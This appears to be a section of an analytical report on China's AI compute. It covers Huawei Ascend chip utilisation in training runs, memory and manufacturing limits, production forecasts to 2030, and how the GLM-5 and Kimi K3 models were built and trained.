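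They also designed the model to suit the chip. Using a simulator, they compared about 10,000 possible designs and chose one with relatively few, wide layers, because Ascend chips do arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of their memory and links. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers of the same width. American developers have little reason to copy such adjustments.

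Huawei's cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly the same design, was pre-trained at about 1,540 tokens a second per H800, more than six times as many. If Huawei trained on the 910B chips that it simulated, the H800's higher peak speed and the difference in utilisation rates explain only about half of that gap. Huawei may also count more operations per token than the six per active parameter used to estimate V3's utilisation.

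Utilisation figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training software for Huawei's SuperPoDs, says it counts only computation for the experts that a token uses and the pairs of tokens that the model compares. For one comparison, it takes a peak speed of about 353 teraFLOP/s from the software's logs. The usual figure for one of the 910C's two dies is 376, so 30% utilisation against the lower peak would be 28% against the higher one.

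### DeepSeek's failed R2 run

DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI cites this as an example of how hard CANN makes Ascend chips to use.

Other companies have completed large runs. China Telecom trained an early version of its TeleChat models on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Liu and colleagues report that the largest TeleChat3 model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, was trained from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend devices.

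These successes are consistent with the R2 story. Huawei employees co-wrote the TeleChat3 report, and China Telecom chose the same kind of wide, shallow design as Pangu to suit the chips. DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia hardware, down to the precision with which the H800 adds up 8-bit products. A developer in that position has to rewrite much of its software before it can start training on Huawei's chips, and each month this takes adds to its lag. Pangu and TeleChat also haven't been among the Chinese models that determine the measured lag. Their training runs show that large-scale training on Ascend is possible, but not that a leading developer could switch without losing time.

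### The models of 2026

In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (June 2026) wrote that Chinese developers widely used domestic chips to run models, but that nobody was known to have pre-trained one of the country's top models on them. The article's examples of training on Chinese chips include Z.ai's image generator GLM-Image, the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The public evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips concerns only a later stage of training, so being listed doesn't prove that a model was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

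Image models can be much smaller projects. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained entirely on 224 chips from Hygon, another Chinese designer. The chips' combined peak speed equals that of about 44 H100s. Even at this scale, the developers needed substantial software work and help from the manufacturer's engineers.

Alibaba is moving to chips of its own design. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman counted it among the developers that relied mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI now lists it with Baidu, Cambricon and Biren among the companies increasing production of their own AI chips. Its own chips give Alibaba a source of compute besides Nvidia and Huawei, but the Chinese chip designers all compete for the same domestic memory. The spread of different chips also divides the work on software. A kernel written for one company's chip may need rewriting for another's, and as developers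 leave Ascend, fewer remain to find and report faults in CANN.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C

A research team separate from DeepSeek carried out the best-documented Ascend training run of 2026. The Shenzhen government announced in June that Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other institutions had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that they updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, rather than the small subset that less compute-intensive methods update.

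*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the institute's technical report, shows that the job was narrow. The team specialised the finished model in operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and transport planning, by training it further on specialist text and about 10,000 worked examples. By comparison, DeepSeek had pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Pro's average score on four sets of operations research problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

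The report is more informative about Huawei's software than about the model. With the publicly available training recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%. Communication made up 52% of the time that the chips spent running kernels. Of that 52%, 25 points came from combining results within layers and between copies of the model, 19 from passing data between pipeline stages, and fewer than 8 from traffic between experts, which CloudMatrix handles well.

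V4's sparse attention was the other main problem because it uses only the most relevant earlier tokens, and collecting them takes many small, irregular memory accesses. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix units busy more than 90% of the time. The sparse attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, but the arithmetic units they relied on were idle for most of that quarter.

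The team raised utilisation to 34.22% by dividing the work differently, moving some tasks between the Ascend chips and the ordinary processors, and rewriting the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent. These software changes nearly tripled the original speed on the same hardware.

Together with the Pangu papers, this result suggests that compute and algorithms don't combine as neatly as the formula for effective compute implies. Huawei reached 52% with a dense model and 30% with a mixture-of-experts model, while the public recipe for V4's more complicated design started below 12%. The methods that save the most operations in theory can be the ones that less mature software runs least efficiently, so part of the saving is lost until someone writes new kernels. Nvidia's customers face this problem too, as the 21% in *Beam Model Technical Report* shows, but far more people work on CUDA.

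### DeepSeek V5

On 3 November 2026, STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, citing several unnamed people in the supply chain. DeepSeek had previously used Ascend mainly to run its models, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

Later reports differ on how far the work has progressed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also describes a plan. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main chip and expects full training in 2027. A Wall Street Journal article later in November, carried by the Hindustan Times, says DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend, again citing unnamed people. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's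 request for comment.

The accounts are consistent if DeepSeek has begun with tests or early stages and will start the main run in 2027. This is plausible because Epoch AI expected mass production of the 950DT, the version with fast memory, to begin only in the second half of 2026. The 950DT would also suit DeepSeek better than the 910C because it supports the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek has used since V3. Its peak speed in that format is about one petaFLOP/s, a third more than the 910C's peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

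Since mid-November, DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot, for example by limiting the length of documents it accepts. The Journal's sources say it did this to free computing power for training.

The Journal's sources argue that a successful V5, trained mainly on Huawei hardware, would show that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. That would be a real advance on the position in June. But "mainly" leaves room for Nvidia chips in some stages. And if V5 were trained with no more compute than V4-Pro, it would prove that Ascend chips are usable, but not that China has enough of them to match the largest American runs.

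### How many chips a frontier run needs

Suppose that a developer wants to carry out a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, in 90 days. The cluster must sustain

5 × 10^26 FLOP / 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Blablová and Rahman give 16-bit peak speeds of 752 teraFLOP/s for the Ascend 910C and 2,250 for Nvidia's B200. With assumed utilisation rates of 30% for the 910C and 40% for the B200, the developer needs

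6.4 × 10^19 / (7.52 × 10^14 × 0.30) ≈ 285,000 Ascend 910Cs

6.4 × 10^19 / (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40) ≈ 71,000 Nvidia B200s

This fourfold difference combines a threefold difference in the chips' peak speeds with only a 1.3-fold difference in utilisation, so perfecting CANN would leave most of the gap. The utilisation assumed for Nvidia may also be too high. At the 21% that *Beam Model Technical Report* gives, the run would take 136,000 B200s.

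The 285,000 Ascend chips would fill about 740 CloudMatrix systems and draw more than 400 megawatts, at 560 kilowatts per system. They amount to 36% of the 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. The table shows how these numbers change with utilisation.

| Utilisation | Basis | Ascend 910Cs | CloudMatrix systems | Power | Share of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.67% | V4-Pro, public recipe | 733,000 | 1,910 | 1,070 MW | 92% |
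| 20% | assumed | 428,000 | 1,110 | 620 MW | 53% |
| 30% | Pangu Ultra MoE | 285,000 | 740 | 415 MW | 36% |
| 34.22% | V4-Pro, optimised | 250,000 | 650 | 365 MW | 31% |
| 52% | Pangu Ultra (dense) | 164,000 | 430 | 240 MW | 21% |

Going from the worst software in the table to the best mixture-of-experts result saves almost 500,000 chips, more than half of Huawei's 2025 production. The dense model's 52% looks better, but a dense model would need more operations to reach the same capability.

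Even the middle rows are probably optimistic for a cluster of this size. The largest Ascend runs described here used 8,192 chips, about 3% of 285,000. If each chip failed once every five years on average, the larger cluster would have a failure about every nine minutes, so its software would have to replace faulty chips without stopping the run. The share of output is also too low if the 800,000 chips include older 910Bs, which are half as fast as the 910C. Huawei's chips are spread across many companies, which use a large part of them to serve models. Huawei has filled one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with its newest chips, but the centre has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to the Journal.

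At 30% utilisation, a run the size of V4-Pro's would need about 5,500 Ascend 910Cs for 90 days, or 15 CloudMatrix systems. That is fewer chips than Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. A run with ten times as much compute would need 55,000 chips for the same period, about 7% of the 2025 output. For a V5 within that range, DeepSeek's main obstacle would be getting the software to work. A run as large as Grok 4's would also require a cluster far larger than any Huawei's customers have described.

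## How much AI compute Huawei can produce by 2030

A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 285,000 Ascend 910Cs for three months. Whether Chinese developers can build clusters that large, and larger ones later, depends on how many chips Huawei makes and how powerful each one is. Epoch AI forecast both in September 2026. In a summary of that forecast, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output.

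### Output in 2026

A chipmaker's output of compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by their average performance. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit for the 910C. Its central estimates for 2026 work out as follows:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 = 0.88 million H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 = 23 million H100-equivalents

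Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is about seven times as fast, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, the figure is still no more than 6%. Huawei's lower utilisation probably makes the real gap wider.

The total of 1.5 million chips matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI calculated the total by adding up the sources of memory, since each type of chip uses a different source. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' peak speeds, and its entries add up to slightly less than 0.88 million because of rounding.

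| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill, where memory speed matters less. Their memory is half as fast as the 910C's, so they are a poor choice for training. The other chips equal about 490,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, that is enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, if the chips were used for nothing else. Huawei therefore already makes enough compute in a year for a 2025 frontier training run. It is less clear whether its output can keep up as those runs grow.

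### Why Huawei's chips are weaker

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for Huawei's current chips. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore has to expose each wafer several times with older machines to print fine details, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, because both companies will improve.

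Huawei can make up for low density by using more silicon per chip, but large dies are hard to make. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die)

In Epoch AI's example, 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives yields of 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 950. Both chips contain two dies, so each wafer would produce more working 950s than 910Cs, but each 950 does about a third less arithmetic than a 910C.

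McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025, noted that Huawei's next chip would be weaker than its current one. It suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make strong chips in China, and that TSMC might have made most or all of the earlier ones. Epoch AI similarly explains that Huawei chose smaller dies to suit a less mature manufacturing process.

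SMIC's next process will raise density by only about 20%. For larger gains, Huawei has to put bigger dies or more of them into each package. Every added die or memory stack is another part that can fail during assembly, and a failed package wastes all its good parts. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times that of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

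Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with a phone chip, for which it reports a 54% increase in transistor density. AI chips would be harder to cool in a stack, because they draw hundreds of watts while a phone chip draws perhaps 10. Yield is a bigger problem, because AI dies are much larger. At the defect density in the example above, both dies would work in about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies, but in fewer than 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies.

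The first Ascend chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack denser dies in 2028, which would give it nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as that year's Ascend chips.

### The memory shortage

For now, Huawei's output depends more on memory than on processors. The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million gigabytes. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of this memory in roughly 300,000 910Bs (64 gigabytes each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 gigabytes each), which took 122 million gigabytes if one package in five failed. The remaining 45 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile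 for another 150,000 and brings the total to the 430,000 in the table.

With this stockpile gone by the end of 2026, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many silicon wafers CXMT will devote to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM per month | Huawei's assumed share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
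| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls as its Chinese competitors make more chips. The model also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so chips completed in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of that year's growth. This delay cuts the estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

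Reports since September suggest that even this reduced estimate may be too high. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, its most advanced memory, met specifications in October, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. According to the Hindustan Times, CXMT has started producing HBM3, but only a fifth of the output is usable. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from late November, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and finds no confirmed production at XMC.

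Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026. At four stacks per chip, they would need almost a million working stacks. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of volume production by late November, unless Huawei has an unknown supplier. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but has not said who makes it. If none of these chips appeared, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall only from 0.88 to about 0.76 million H100-equivalents. The delay would reduce output more in 2027, when there is no stockpile left to fill the gap.

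Epoch AI assumes memory stays the limit through 2028 and SMIC can supply enough processors. A rough calculation supports this for 2026. A standard wafer holds about 140 of the 950's dies. At a yield of 35%, about 49 of them work, enough for about 25 chips, so making 750,000 chips a year takes about 2,500 wafers a month. If only one die in ten worked, it would take about 9,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC aims to expand its most advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting level of about 20,000. Phone chips and other customers need some of those wafers, and the Hindustan Times describes SMIC's expansion as slow. If processors or packaging run short before memory does, the forecast is too high.

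### From scarce memory to weak chips

The 25-fold gap is based on Huawei's chips with every kind of memory. Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, that is only the 240,000 chips that use memory from CXMT and XMC, and Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM reaches just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about a hundredth of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

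The second estimate helps judge what happens when the stockpile runs out, but it doesn't measure what China can make by itself, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory CXMT could supply. Adding those 750,000 chips raises the 2026 total to about 500,000 H100-equivalents and reduces the gap from nearly 200 times to about 46 times.

The gap can be split into how much usable memory each company gets and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. The table shows Nvidia's advantage over Huawei when Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

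| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Huawei's main problem in 2026 is a shortage of memory. By 2028, CXMT's growth removes most of that shortage, but Nvidia's chips will have become much faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip of 2028, Rubin Ultra, to perform 38 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with 256 gigabytes of memory. In Huawei's original roadmap, the Ascend 960 performs 4 petaFLOP/s with 288 gigabytes. An extra gigabyte of HBM would then add about one-ninth as much compute for Huawei as for Nvidia.

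Huawei could put less memory on each chip and so make more chips from the same memory supply. That would require more processors from SMIC, which might then become the bottleneck. Even if Huawei managed to pair as much compute with each gigabyte as Nvidia does, the elevenfold difference in memory would remain.

### Smuggling and the optimistic case for 2030

Smuggling more HBM would raise Huawei's output, but Huawei would need enormous amounts. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls the case implausible.

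Epoch AI roughly estimates Huawei's 2030 output using deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, although some estimates put the total at 1.4 million, and that they will devote 30% of these to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

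It is also less than Nvidia made in 2026, and in that sense Huawei would be four years behind. Much of the gap in 2030 therefore comes from Nvidia's growth. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, the same Chinese expansion would bring Huawei to between half and four fifths of that level. Nothing in Nvidia's plans suggests its growth will stop, but a long interruption at TSMC, for instance, would change the comparison faster than anything Huawei could do.

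### Earlier forecasts were too low

McGuire reached a similar conclusion nine months before Epoch AI, using two scenarios for Huawei's production. He assumed Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025, 6.75 million in 2026 and about 10 million in 2027.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median case, chips | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| High case, chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
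| High case, share of Nvidia's compute | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share falls to 1% in 2027. McGuire used these results to argue against letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He described the high case as very aggressive, but its chip count for 2025 matches Epoch AI's later estimate. Some of the chips in that estimate, however, were 910Bs, which are slower than the 910Cs in McGuire's scenario.

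Other forecasts for 2025 were further off. The US Commerce Department expected all of China to make 200,000 AI chips, SemiAnalysis expected 200,000–300,000 finished Ascends, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected at most 400,000. If Epoch AI is right, actual production was two to four times as high as these forecasts.

Foreign parts probably explain most of the surprise. McGuire notes that TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, and the stockpile of foreign memory let Huawei finish chips it could not have finished with Chinese HBM alone. The analysts underestimated Huawei's ability to get around the controls more than they underestimated what Chinese factories could make. That mistake is less likely to recur once the stockpile is gone.

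The 950PR is a better reason to doubt pessimistic forecasts. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies of all kinds in 2026. At two dies per chip, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips need 3 million dies. Huawei found a way to sell hundreds of thousands of chips without HBM by using them for a task that suits slower memory. Its published plans through 2029 don't include the same approach for its main chips, but plans can change if the shortage lasts.

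### Huawei's faster roadmap

On 17 September 2026, Huawei brought forward two of its next-generation Ascend chips: the 960DT, which is for training, and the 960PR, which is now due one quarter early (Huawei, *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, 2026). The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Speeds are in petaFLOP/s.

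| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The Ascend 960DT, available early in 2027, narrows the gap between Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times that year, which corresponds to 35 petaFLOP/s for Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic and 2 for the Ascend 950. The 960DT reduces that to just under nine times. But the Ascend 980, planned for 2029, would still be slower in 4-bit arithmetic than the Rubin chip due in late 2026.

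Launching the 960DT earlier adds little to total output while memory is scarce. The 960DT does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 950DT but also carries twice as much memory, so a given supply of HBM supports the same amount of compute with either chip. That supply supports a third less compute with the 960DT than with the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026.

The 960DT also needs better memory. Eight 12-layer stacks of full-speed HBM3E would provide its 288 gigabytes of capacity and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. CXMT's HBM3E doesn't yet reach that speed, and Epoch AI thinks the company is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones.

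Most of the other improvements are in 4-bit arithmetic. The 970 and 980 will be about four times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, up from twice as fast in earlier chips. This helps more with running models than with training them, for which DeepSeek, for example, has used 8-bit numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 970 will be slightly slower than the 4 petaFLOP/s it would have reached if speed had doubled every generation.

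The new figures therefore lower the optimistic 2030 case in 8-bit arithmetic and raise it in 4-bit. Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980 would perform 16 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit, or 8 in 8-bit by the old ratio. With the new 8-bit figure of 7.2, Huawei's output would be 10% lower. In 4-bit, it would be 75% higher, or 21–32% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

Huawei has fallen short of its specifications before. The first product with the 950PR reached 1.56 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic instead of the planned 2, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. In September, Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for one data centre, half the number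 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Bandwidth, price and other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei trails Nvidia most in peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output using Chinese HBM will have 1.4% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, when the equivalent figure for compute will be about a third as large. Bandwidth matters most when a model generates text, so China's disadvantage should be smaller in running models than in training them.

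Huawei's chips also compare better when price is taken into account. Assuming the 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. However, The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60% because components were scarce. If $20,000 was the price before that increase, the B300 provides 5.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and more bandwidth per dollar as well.

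Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, sees the "effective gap" narrowing through better packaging, networks and software. That is possible even if the production figures are right, because these improvements raise utilisation, which H100-equivalents don't measure. But the improvements would have to be very large to matter much against a 25-fold gap, and Nvidia is working on the same things.

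If Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes, all Chinese companies together would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. Market shares suggest that Huawei's portion is smaller. The Hindustan Times cites one broker's estimate that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market in 2025, and a separate estimate by the bank UBS that all domestic chipmakers had 40%. If Huawei makes only half of China's AI compute, the national total is closer to 8% of Nvidia's. But companies outside China other than Nvidia make AI chips too, and McGuire calculated that Google's 2025 chips had about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

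The other Chinese companies need the same memory as Huawei, so their growth will not simply add to Huawei's. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, are testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028. This is consistent with Epoch AI because the UBS figure is a share of whatever China can buy. If foreign chips disappear from the market, the domestic share rises even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before.

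### What would have to be wrong

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the forecast depends on each. The starting point is Epoch AI's 2028 estimate with Chinese HBM only. The smuggling case is also Epoch AI's, and the other results follow from figures already given and one new figure, CXMT's total capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's planned factories could take it past 600,000 wafers a month for all kinds of memory.

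| Change to the 2028 estimate | Huawei's output, million H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 1% |
| Huawei makes only Ascend 970s instead of 960s | 1.8 | 2% |
| Production is four times the forecast, the largest error for 2025 | 4 | 4% |
| CXMT uses all 600,000 wafers for HBM | 6 | 6% |
| Huawei pairs as much compute with each gigabyte as Nvidia | 9 | 9% |
| Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM | 11 | 11% |

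Several assumptions would have to be wrong at once for Huawei to come near Nvidia in AI compute production. Even ten times as much smuggling and a complete switch to the Ascend 970 would together bring Huawei to only about 20% of Nvidia's output.

The estimate for Nvidia is uncertain too. Reports of Rubin Ultra's memory have ranged from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte per chip. If each chip needs 1 terabyte instead of the assumed 256 gigabytes, Nvidia's memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many, and Huawei's share could rise to about 4%. Epoch AI's confidence intervals cover some of this uncertainty, and it finds a gap of more than 20 times even at their extremes.

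The forecast matters much less for the lag between Chinese and frontier models. In the catch-up formula, if the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls 20-fold each year and the leader's training compute grows fivefold, raising the leader's compute advantage from 16 times to 100 times adds about five months to the lag. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed only threefold a year and the follower has no other help, the same increase adds about eight months. A fourfold error in the forecast of Huawei's production would change the lag by four to six months.

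These numbers leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent and still use for training. Because of those chips, Huawei's yearly output doesn't yet determine the compute ratio between leading developers. Huawei's limits will affect the lag more as the supply of Nvidia chips shrinks.

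## GLM-5 and Kimi K3: how Chinese labs stayed close in 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train it. Epoch AI's speculative estimates are about ten times as high for GPT-5 and more than 70 times as high for Grok 4. Under the lag formula, those ratios imply lags of ten and 19 months, assuming threefold yearly progress in algorithms and no delay in methods. But CAISI placed GLM-5.2, released in June, only about six months behind the frontier, and scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, four to six months behind.

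Chinese developers may be doing better than the formula predicts because they have better methods, or because they save effort by knowing what has already worked elsewhere. They may be copying American models, or their models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. American companies may also be spreading their compute over so many customers and experiments that any single model gets only a small part of it.

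### How Z.ai made the GLM-5 series

*GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.5. Only 40 billion are active for each token, up from 32 billion, so the compute needed to train on each token rose by just a quarter. Z.ai trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens. The data includes about ten million pairs of issues reported in software projects and the code changes developers proposed in response.

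Z.ai took GLM-5's sparse attention from DeepSeek-V3.2. For each token, the model attends to only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, which reduces the computation for attention on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

Z.ai then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three rounds, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general use. Some attempts at agent tasks take far longer than others, and chips that finish early must wait for the slowest. Z.ai therefore generated attempts and updated the model in separate processes, so that neither had to wait for the other. The drawback is that the model learns from attempts made by slightly outdated versions of itself, so the software limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed too much since the attempt was generated.

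Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more post-training, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). The added post-training used more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists ECI scores of 151.8 for GLM-5.2 and 155.6 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai gained those 3.8 points in two months, while the American frontier would take more than three at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

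### How Moonshot made Kimi K3

Moonshot instead trained a much larger model. Its previous generation, described in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), had 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The new model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active parameters at 104 billion, drawing on K3's published configuration.

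If Moonshot trained K3 on between 15.5 trillion tokens, the amount used for K2, and 33 trillion, the amount used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training took 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three to seven times K2's compute, and the upper end is about the same as GPT-4's.

In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention with what Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Computation in these layers grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. A fixed summary loses detail, so the other 24 layers can still access every earlier token. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers, which would otherwise reach it only in diluted form.

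K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. With so many experts, it is difficult to spread the load evenly among them. genaiassembling explains in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that DeepSeek-V3 adjusted each expert's bias by a fixed step, which reacts slowly when the load shifts. K3's software instead calculates the bias directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

For post-training, Moonshot built nine teacher models, one for each combination of three kinds of work (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then distilled all nine into one model. Training and testing used 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines where a model can safely run code. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development.

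### Which chips trained them

The South China Morning Post reports that Moonshot has confirmed it trained K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2, on Nvidia H800s. Moonshot's announcement of K3 does not name the training chips, but OODA Loop cites three unnamed people who say the company used Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, says the training took place at a data centre in Thailand.

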